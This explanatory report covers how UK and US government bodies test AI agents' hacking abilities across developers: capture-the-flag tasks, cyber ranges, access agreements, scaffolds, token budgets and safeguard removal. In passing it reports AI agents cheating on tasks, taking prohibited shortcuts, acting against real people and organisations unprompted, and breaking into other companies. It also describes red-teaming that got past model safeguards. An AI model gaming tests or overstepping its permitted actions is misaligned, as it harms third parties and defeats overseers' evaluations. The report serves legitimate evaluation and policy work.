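# Government cyber evaluations of AI agents from several developers: how they are organised and what they can show

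## What is an agentic cyber evaluation, and why do governments test several developers' models?

An agentic cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can hack on its own. The system receives a goal, such as reading a protected file on another machine, and a computer to work from. It acts step by step until it succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. AI developers run these tests on their own models, while a few government bodies put models from several companies through the same tasks. The main government bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which changed its name in the autumn of 2026.

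Testers have had to make their tasks harder quickly. In April 2026, AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that two years earlier the best models could barely finish beginner-level exercises. By then Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, which AISI estimated would take human professionals days.

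### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It can write a command that lists the files on a computer, but it cannot run the command. Engineers turn the model into an agent by adding software, called a scaffold, that gives it instructions and tools and keeps a record of what has happened so far. In a cyber evaluation, the main tool is usually a command line, sometimes with a browser as well.

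The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model takes that result into account when it writes its next request. The text grows with each step, but the model does not change.

In an invented example, a tester sets up two virtual machines isolated from all other systems. One hosts a small company website with a planted weakness and a file containing a random string of characters. The other is the agent's workstation. The tester instructs the agent to find and submit the string without touching anything beyond the two machines. The model writes a short plan and issues a command to check what services the target machine offers. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which indicates a web server. The model reads the site's pages, tries to exploit a suspected weakness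 and gets an error. It then tries several variations. By the fortieth step, the accumulated text is too long for the model to process, so the scaffold has the model summarise it and keeps only the summary. At step sixty-one, the agent gets in, finds the file and submits the string. A scoring program compares the string with the right answer and records a pass.

A run is everything from the first instruction until the agent stops, and the transcript is the stored record of what the agent wrote, did and received. Each run has a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the budget in the example had run out at step fifty, the scoring program would have recorded a failure, although the agent was eleven steps from the answer. The result also depends partly on chance, because the same model may take a different path each time. Testers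 therefore repeat each task and calculate a success rate, which is 70 per cent if the agent passes seven of ten runs.

The scoring program in this example checks only the string, so an agent would pass whether it used the planted weakness or ignored the instruction about the two machines. A tester has to read the transcript to find out which happened.

### What the different tests measure

In many AI tests, the tester asks a model questions and grades the answers, with no agent involved. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 per cent of its 600 questions accurately, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Such a test measures what a model knows and what it will reveal. AISI began its cyber testing in 2023 by probing models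 through chat. But question-and-answer tests miss much of the skill of hacking, because an attacker spends much of the time finding out why the last attempt failed.

AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, which introduced a software framework for building these tests, uses "agentic" only for tasks in which an AI agent pursues a cybersecurity goal autonomously. The smaller of these are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from human hacking contests. The agent must find a hidden string, the flag, in a simulated environment, and each task has clear rules and an intended route to the solution, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains. AISI has 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The skills tested include cryptography, attacking websites and reverse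 engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). For the Mythos Preview comparison, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier tiers and up to 50 million on the two harder ones.

Capture-the-flag tasks are convenient for comparing models because they are cheap to repeat and have unambiguous answers, but each tests only one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives this as a reason the institute moved to something larger, adding that the tasks were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring a defended network would have. AISI had also been adapting public challenges, which often have published solutions that a model may have been trained on.

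The larger format is the cyber range, a simulated network of several machines on which the agent must complete a long sequence of steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Agents had up to 100 million tokens per run. The score is the number of steps completed, so partial progress counts. A range also tests persistence, meaning whether the agent can stick to a plan, use what it learned on one machine when attacking the next, and recover from a dead end.

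Both failures and successes on a range need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a second range that imitates industrial control equipment, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, which left its skill with industrial systems largely unmeasured. Successes are also limited evidence. Ghanem's talk described defensive tooling as part of the design, but more than a year later AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its claim to small, weakly defended networks where the attacker already has a foothold.

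### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Testers can use the same cyber range to study three things about an agent: the most it can do (capability), what it tends to do unasked (propensity), and whether the developer's safeguards work. Each needs its own set-up, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

To measure capability, testers try to get the best performance the model can give. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it involves good tools, clear prompts, a generous budget and the removal of safeguards. The safeguard that matters most here is the cyber classifier, a developer's filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. If an agent scores zero with the classifier on, the model may lack the skill or the filter may have blocked it, and the score doesn't show which. Governments care about the difference because filters sometimes fail. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation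 and Technology (DSIT) noted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that determined people could break a system's safeguards or take advantage of poorly secured model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone can run the model without the developer's filters.

AISI explained in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that it deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with classifiers off and in some cases with access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have that access too. Even under these conditions, a capability score is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger token budget.

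A test of propensity, meaning what an agent is inclined to do, needs almost the opposite design from a test of ability. When an agent attacks a network because a tester told it to, the result shows its ability but not its inclinations. AISI stated explicitly that it had directed Mythos Preview to attack. To test propensity, the tester gives agents a legitimate goal, leaves open a route that the rules forbid or that nobody intended, and reads the transcripts to see how often they take it. The Decoder reports that AISI did this with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, looking for shortcuts, workarounds and prohibited actions.

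One clean success is enough to show that a model can do something, but measuring a tendency means estimating how often the model does it, which takes many runs under conditions close to ordinary use. Capability tests deliberately depart from those conditions, so they are poorly suited to measuring tendencies. In July 2026, agents in an AISI capability exercise acted against real people and organisations without being instructed to, and the institute cautioned that its own configuration had partly enabled the behaviour.

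In a safeguard test, testers leave the filters on and measure how often they can get past them, or how much effort it takes. Raconteur, a business magazine, reports that testers in one such exercise made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models and elicited more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each behaviour came from a separate attempt, about one attempt in thirty succeeded. Every model failed at least once, so knowing that a safeguard can fail hardly distinguishes one developer from another, but how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take might.

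### The two government testers

The UK government set up AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A minister later changed "Safety" to "Security", telling Parliament that the team had always focused on serious risks with security implications and that the new name reflected this better. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within DSIT, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It lists cyber misuse, safeguards and alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended) as separate research areas, which roughly matches the division between capability, safeguards and propensity.

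AISI does not license models. DSIT told Parliament at the outset that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. That had not changed three years later. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that in November 2026 a committee of MPs asked for a new regulator, separate from AISI, with legal powers to delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The committee wanted AISI to keep supplying technical evidence.

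The American body also dates from November 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and turned its mission towards competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026, though its earlier model assessments carry the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it a remit to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cyber capabilities, but no power to approve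 or block a release.

The American centre was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026). The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

### What a common tester adds

Developers publish their own cyber results, but DSIT argued for government testing in 2023 on the grounds that companies' evaluations followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify them. The MPs' inquiry found much the same problem in 2026. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own systems meet them.

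A single tester can at least hold the tasks and the scoring rule constant. Suppose one company reports that its model solves 80 per cent of its in-house hacking tasks and another reports 60 per cent. A reader can't tell whether the gap comes from the models or the tasks. If one institute runs both models on the same tasks, the tasks can't explain the gap. Shared tasks also allow conclusions about the field as a whole, which would be hard to draw from the companies' separate reports. Digital Watch reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did well on the tasks that had already shown a jump for Mythos Preview, AISI suggested that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

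DSIT argued that some national-security tests also require knowledge that only a government holds. A government can also keep its test tasks private. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well on familiar questions without a matching gain in general ability. His company builds such tests and has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound and applies equally to hacking exercises.

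The tester also has less at stake in the result than a company with a model to sell, though it still has interests of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on the developers' goodwill. AISI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. The American centre's remit includes assessing the systems of "adversary" countries and helping to secure American dominance of international standards, so it is hardly disinterested when it compares an American model with a Chinese one. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted as a result.

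A shared test can still be flawed, and a flaw affects every developer's score at once, perhaps unevenly if one model copes with it better than another. The tasks are also shared only within one institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, has users in the United States. But two institutes can run the same software with different tasks, budgets and scaffolds, so a British score and an American score for the same model may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American testers.

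## Who gives government testers access to models, and on what terms?

Governments mostly need developers' permission to test unreleased AI models. Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a company to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements, and a developer can decline to share a particular model. A developer's own government can also interfere. In September 2026, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers.

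### The American agreements

The British and American institutes began by testing together. In August 2024, the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it joined AISI in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The two institutes published their findings in November and December. The tests covered hacking, biology and software development, and the institutes called the results preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

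In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI did not name the earlier partners, but The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which brings the total to five developers.

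The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. CAISI gave no breakdown by developer or subject, so it is unclear how many involved hacking.

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. An outsider would struggle to get such models any other way, because the versions companies sell to the public include filters.

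The agreements also support testing in classified environments, meaning computer systems cleared for secret information. Outside researchers cannot check results produced there. Specialists from other parts of government may take part in the evaluations. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

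In its announcement, CAISI did not say how long testers get with a model, whether a developer can comment on findings before publication, or whether a company can leave the agreement at any time. These terms would affect how much CAISI's results are worth.

The Associated Press reported that the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. It gave neither an exact date nor a reason for the halt. Officials may still be reading evaluations produced under the agreements, but outsiders can no longer use them to compare developers.

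The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. The Associated Press notes that some people think the centre's informal reporting line to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

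### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a separate arrangement for testing models' hacking ability. Mingyan Liu describes how it works in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A small group of national-security officials builds a classified set of tests and sets a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which are selected organisations that include critical infrastructure firms.

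Developers take part voluntarily. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the administration finished the testing framework by the order's deadline and was inviting developers to join. The White House announced this on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies. It invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework more than a month later.

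Liu mainly objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it. If the NSA sets the standard badly, no outside expert would be able to tell. Liu also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company deserves early access.

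Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, and many of their staff already have the necessary facilities and clearances. Government officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and money but considers this manageable. The proposal would do more to make assessment independent of the developers than of the government, since the centres already work for the agencies that run the tests.

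The order could produce a good comparison of American models, because every participating developer would face the same tests. But only officials can make that comparison while the tests, the threshold and the results stay secret. Outsiders also can't easily tell how the new tests relate to the ones CAISI was already running.

### The dispute over British access

AISI has voluntary agreements with major developers, under which it receives models before release. These agreements came under strain from June 2026, when the US government placed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to *Anthropic отказала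 Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an article on the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika that cites the Financial Times.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that it offered only to approved partners. AISI was not one of them, although similar American organisations were. IT Pro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but Minval Politika reports that the company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but had no confirmation.

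At that point AISI had lost access to one model. The Cabinet Office stressed that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before, ahead of its public release.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard.

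Accounts differ on whether this was new. A senior US official told Politico that it had been American policy for every new frontier model, while Bloomberg described it as a change. AISI's early access to Astra seems to support Bloomberg, but both could be right if American officials had already finished with Astra when AISI received it.

The White House had asked for the first look, not a ban on British testing. For AISI, though, a delay can be almost as damaging as a refusal. If the American review lasts until launch day, British testers can only report on a model the public is already using, too late for the developer to fix problems before release.

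The British Parliament wanted to know how much access AISI had lost. The Indian Express reports that, in a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. So Anthropic had not singled out AISI. It is unclear from the letter whether the company or the US government imposed the restriction.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately responded to questions about the report.

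Also in October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model does not show that AISI had regained all the access it had lost. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan was confident about future access but cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

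### Three ways to get hold of a model

A government can get a model to test in three ways: by voluntary agreement, by downloading an open-weight model or, in the European Union, by using a legal power.

| Route | Whose consent is needed | Earliest access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer's and, in practice, sometimes its home government's | Before release | Developers often reduce or remove them |
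| Open weights | Nobody's | When the developer publishes the weights | The tester can run the model without the developer's filters |
| EU legal power | Nobody's, but the European Commission needs legal grounds | Generally once the model is on the EU market | Depends on the access the Commission asks for |

Open weights give testers the most freedom. No company or government can take back a copy they have already downloaded. They can rerun the same version years later, and other researchers can check the result on an identical model. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, and testers can examine Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, in the same way. The drawback is that once testers can download a model, so can everyone else, and a warning comes too late to stop the release. Testers also can't use this approach on the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic,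 because the companies keep those weights private.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, or to appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power when a developer's documents do not settle whether the developer is obeying the Act, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, and for source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

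This gives the Commission leverage that AISI and CAISI lack, but the Act applies to models on the EU market. It gives the Commission no clear right to access a model before release, and a developer might avoid evaluation by keeping the model out of the EU.

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to 12 selected American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, published by The Decoder, reports that Politico contacted officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The Commission's AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic but did not answer when asked whether it had access to Mythos.

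AISI had no legal power, but it had already tested the model and published its assessment. The Commission's evaluation power had not yet taken effect. Even if it had, it is doubtful that the Commission could have used it on a model Anthropic was offering to so few organisations.

### The case for voluntary access and the case against it

The Mythos Preview episode is good evidence for voluntary access. A tester that already works with a developer can start as soon as the developer is ready, without first making a legal case for access. CAISI says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI.

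Trust also affects what a developer provides. A company that sees the tester as a collaborator has some reason to remove safeguards and help testers get the model's best performance, because it can use the findings to improve its product. Legal powers can compel access more easily than this kind of help, since a company that expects a fine has more reason to supply only what the law requires.

In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during its development), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for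 its results.

CAISI's public description of its own access is much narrower. It mentions models with reduced safeguards but not training data or a series of checkpoints. Training data and checkpoints could help a tester find out when in training an unwanted behaviour appeared, which is difficult with the finished model alone.

Still, OpenAI chose these evaluators and decided what each would see. The Associated Press pointed out that companies can limit an outside firm's access or stop using the firm. In the same report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing has left if developers hire their own evaluators. One reasonable answer is that a government can test every developer's models on the same tasks, including tasks based on secret information, as long as the developers keep taking part.

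The main weakness of voluntary access is that some models may be missing from the tests, which is a serious problem for anyone comparing developers. The missing models are unlikely to be a random sample, because developers and governments have most reason to restrict the models with the strongest hacking skills, which a comparison most needs to include. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for cybersecurity, according to Minval Politika. A British ranking from early September that left it out could have put Anthropic behind OpenAI only because AISI had tested OpenAI's best model and not Anthropic's.

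Dependence on the developers could also make a tester cautious about publishing embarrassing results. AISI published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents using Mythos 5 shortly before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was probably not retaliating, because it kept the new model from every organisation outside the United States. But a tester can feel pressure merely because it thinks retaliation is possible.

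OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI examines, has also asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is awkward for a testing body, although a stronger tester would be welcome and there is no sign that OpenAI attached conditions.

A legal duty to submit models would stop developers from refusing access because they were busy or annoyed. It would not have settled the British dispute, though, if the US government was the obstacle. Parliament could bar a model from the British market until AISI had tested it, but it could not make the US government let the model leave the country, so Britain might have had neither the test nor the model.

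The British government still relies on persuasion. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He announced no legal duty to accept the offer. The Budget had set aside £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

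Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. This might strengthen the institute's bargaining position, because a company would find it harder to turn away a tester whose results several governments relied on. It would help less if the developer's own government objected.

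## How is the same test given to models from different developers?

Testers comparing models from several developers try to keep everything except the model the same. This is difficult because an agent's result also depends on its tools, instructions and budget, and a setting that suits one model can make another perform worse. One test given to many models is AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, which testers have run on models from at least five developers in the United States and China.

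Some of the best public evidence on how much the settings matter comes from a joint exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes. The exercise was under way by July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by the UK on hacking.

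AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models, which they anonymised as Model E and Model F. They used two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 that proved much easier. All three testers started from the same baseline, which gave the models ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a command line and a tool for running Python programs. Each tester then changed one setting at a time. Institutes from Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

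The choice of task set affected the success rate more than anything else, including the choice of model. Changes to the prompts, tools and token limit made little difference. Among the settings, only temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a clear effect, and only on Model E. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39 per cent as testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. (Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F in their closing summary, but their detailed results point to Model E.) The exercise was about testing methods and hid the developers' names, so its results can't be used to rank companies. Newer models may also respond differently.

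### Choosing the tasks

AISI sorts its shorter hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for those with about one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years and 8 for more than ten. The full set had grown to 96, but AISI used only these 70 so it could compare new models with older ones.

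The mix of tasks can favour a developer, because a model that is unusually good at cryptography will score higher on a test with many cryptography tasks. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) combined results from several task sets into one score per model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50 per cent chance on a task, a model 400 points ahead has a chance of about 91 per cent.

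The other models' scores drew on several areas of hacking, but Kimi K3's came only from ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about weaknesses in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. CAISI therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but a margin calculated from 41 similar tasks can't fully account for skills those tasks didn't test.

Testers also estimate how long a task would take a human expert. An error in AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones would make every model look better or worse compared with humans, but it wouldn't change the models' ranking on that range. Such errors matter more for a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI uses 80 per cent reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If AISI overestimated the human time for one kind of task,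 models that did well on that kind would get overly long time horizons.

Tasks also have to be hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's time-horizon set, even with only 2.5 million tokens each. When tasks are that easy, a much stronger model may score only slightly higher than its nearest rival.

### Building a range that agents can solve

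AISI credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building its ranges, in a statement in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines across four sections of a network. The Decoder notes that the agent starts with access to the network but no login details. The agent must reach a protected database, and the range has a deliberate path to it of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones.

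Testers need to know that the path works, because a score of zero on a broken range doesn't measure the model's ability. One complete run by a person or an agent proves this. Smaller faults are harder to spot. On one Intercode task in the joint exercise, the agent tried to download a file that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. The instructions for another task misnamed a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

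A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The search was crude, and Seah and colleagues thought that a more capable model could have solved the affected tasks another way. Even so, Model F may have lost more marks because of faulty test machines than Model E did. Seah and colleagues suggested that testers consider excluding tasks on which agents repeatedly fail for this reason. To keep the comparison fair, testers would have to exclude each such task for every model.

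The Last Ones range has no defenders, which makes the test easier to repeat. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need active defenders, although defenders make a test more expensive and its result dependent on their skill. Defenders would also complicate comparisons between developers, since a team that had just faced one company's agent might be better prepared for the next.

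### One scaffold for all models or the best one for each

AISI used a standard scaffold on The Last Ones, with tools that included ordinary security-testing software. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe this set-up in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used a similar one to compare six OpenAI and Anthropic models on subjects other than hacking.

Even a shared scaffold involves choices that suit some models better than others. In the comparison on other subjects, every model had to summarise its record once it passed 130,000 tokens, because the model with the smallest capacity could read only 200,000 at once. Models that could have read more of the full record also had to work from a summary. The researchers set reasoning effort to "high" on OpenAI's models and "xhigh" on Anthropic's, and it is hard to know whether the two settings correspond to the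 same amount of effort.

The joint exercise had a similar problem with temperature. Both models ran at the same temperatures, but Model F had other settings that ruled out the least likely words. This may be why raising the temperature harmed its performance so little.

A developer may also have trained its model to work with particular tools. If so, a common scaffold partly measures how well the model works with unfamiliar ones. In the joint exercise, Model E's score dropped most when testers removed its command-line tools, while for Model F it made little difference which tool they removed. The overall effect on success was small because both models found simple substitutes, but these took much more work. On Intercode, removing the Python tool increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tighter token budget, removing the tool might have changed the scores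 much more.

Testers can instead tune the scaffold for each model, choosing the tools, prompts and settings that work best for it. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but differences in scores may then come from the tuning rather than the models. Testers may know one company's models better, or get helpful advice from one developer and none from another.

Suppose Model A solves 50 out of 100 tasks with a common scaffold and Model B solves 40. The testers then spend a week tuning the scaffold for each model, after which A solves 55 and B solves 65. The ranking reverses, but both results are correct. The common scaffold shows which model does better with that set of tools, while tuning gives a better idea of the most each model can do. A government worried about attacks has more reason to care about the tuned result, provided the testers put the same effort into both models.

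Published advice supports both tailoring the test setup to each model and keeping it the same. Seah and colleagues recommend quick trials to find the best settings for each model before the full test. To track progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same procedure and range of budgets, or accounting explicitly for any differences. They acknowledge that comparable conditions may not reveal everything a model can do. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested and said it had probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

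Publishing both results would be the most informative, with equal tuning time for each model and separate practice tasks for the tuning. However, this would take at least twice as many runs.

### Token budgets, time limits and repeated attempts

A token budget that is more than enough for one model may be too small for another. AISI and the testing company Irregular studied this by giving agents much larger budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so a low budget can hide much of a new model's lead.

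In the joint exercise, by contrast, doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. But testers with a very small budget would probably have ranked Model F first. On Intercode, it passed a 50 per cent success rate with only 125,000 tokens per attempt, while Model E made slower progress but finished ahead.

Equal token budgets can also mean very different costs. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, which a comparison at equal tokens doesn't show. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success instead, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

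Time limits can disadvantage a model just because its provider's servers are slow. McFadyen and colleagues mainly limited tokens instead. They also limited each model response to 90 minutes, but reran any attempt that hit that limit. In the joint exercise, Model E took longer than Model F in both its successful and failed attempts, so a strict time limit would have hurt Model E more.

In the joint exercise, uncertainty about the success rate shrank over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49 per cent of Intercode tasks, and Model F did so in 57 per cent. If testers count a task as solved when the agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts, an erratic model can score as well as a reliable one.

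A model given more attempts has more chances to produce a high-scoring best run. In its April 2026 comparison on The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten runs each with the full 100 million tokens. Several older models had only five runs at that budget, so their averages are less certain. GPT-4o can't be compared with the others at the full budget because it had no runs above 10 million tokens.

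AISI disclosed these differences, but many testers don't. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on AI tests and found that 42 did not state a token limit and 34 did not state the number of attempts at each task.

### Removing the safeguards

When AISI and CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with closed American models, they tested the American models with system-level safeguards disabled so that strict filters wouldn't lower their scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. But because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their tests on it, so they tested it less thoroughly than the American models.

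A model may still refuse tasks after a filter is switched off, because its developer has also trained it to refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering, and the testers retried them. Retrying a short task loses little work, but a refusal near the end of a long range could waste most of a run. Testers need to record refusals separately from failures, or a model from a more cautious developer will look less capable than it is.

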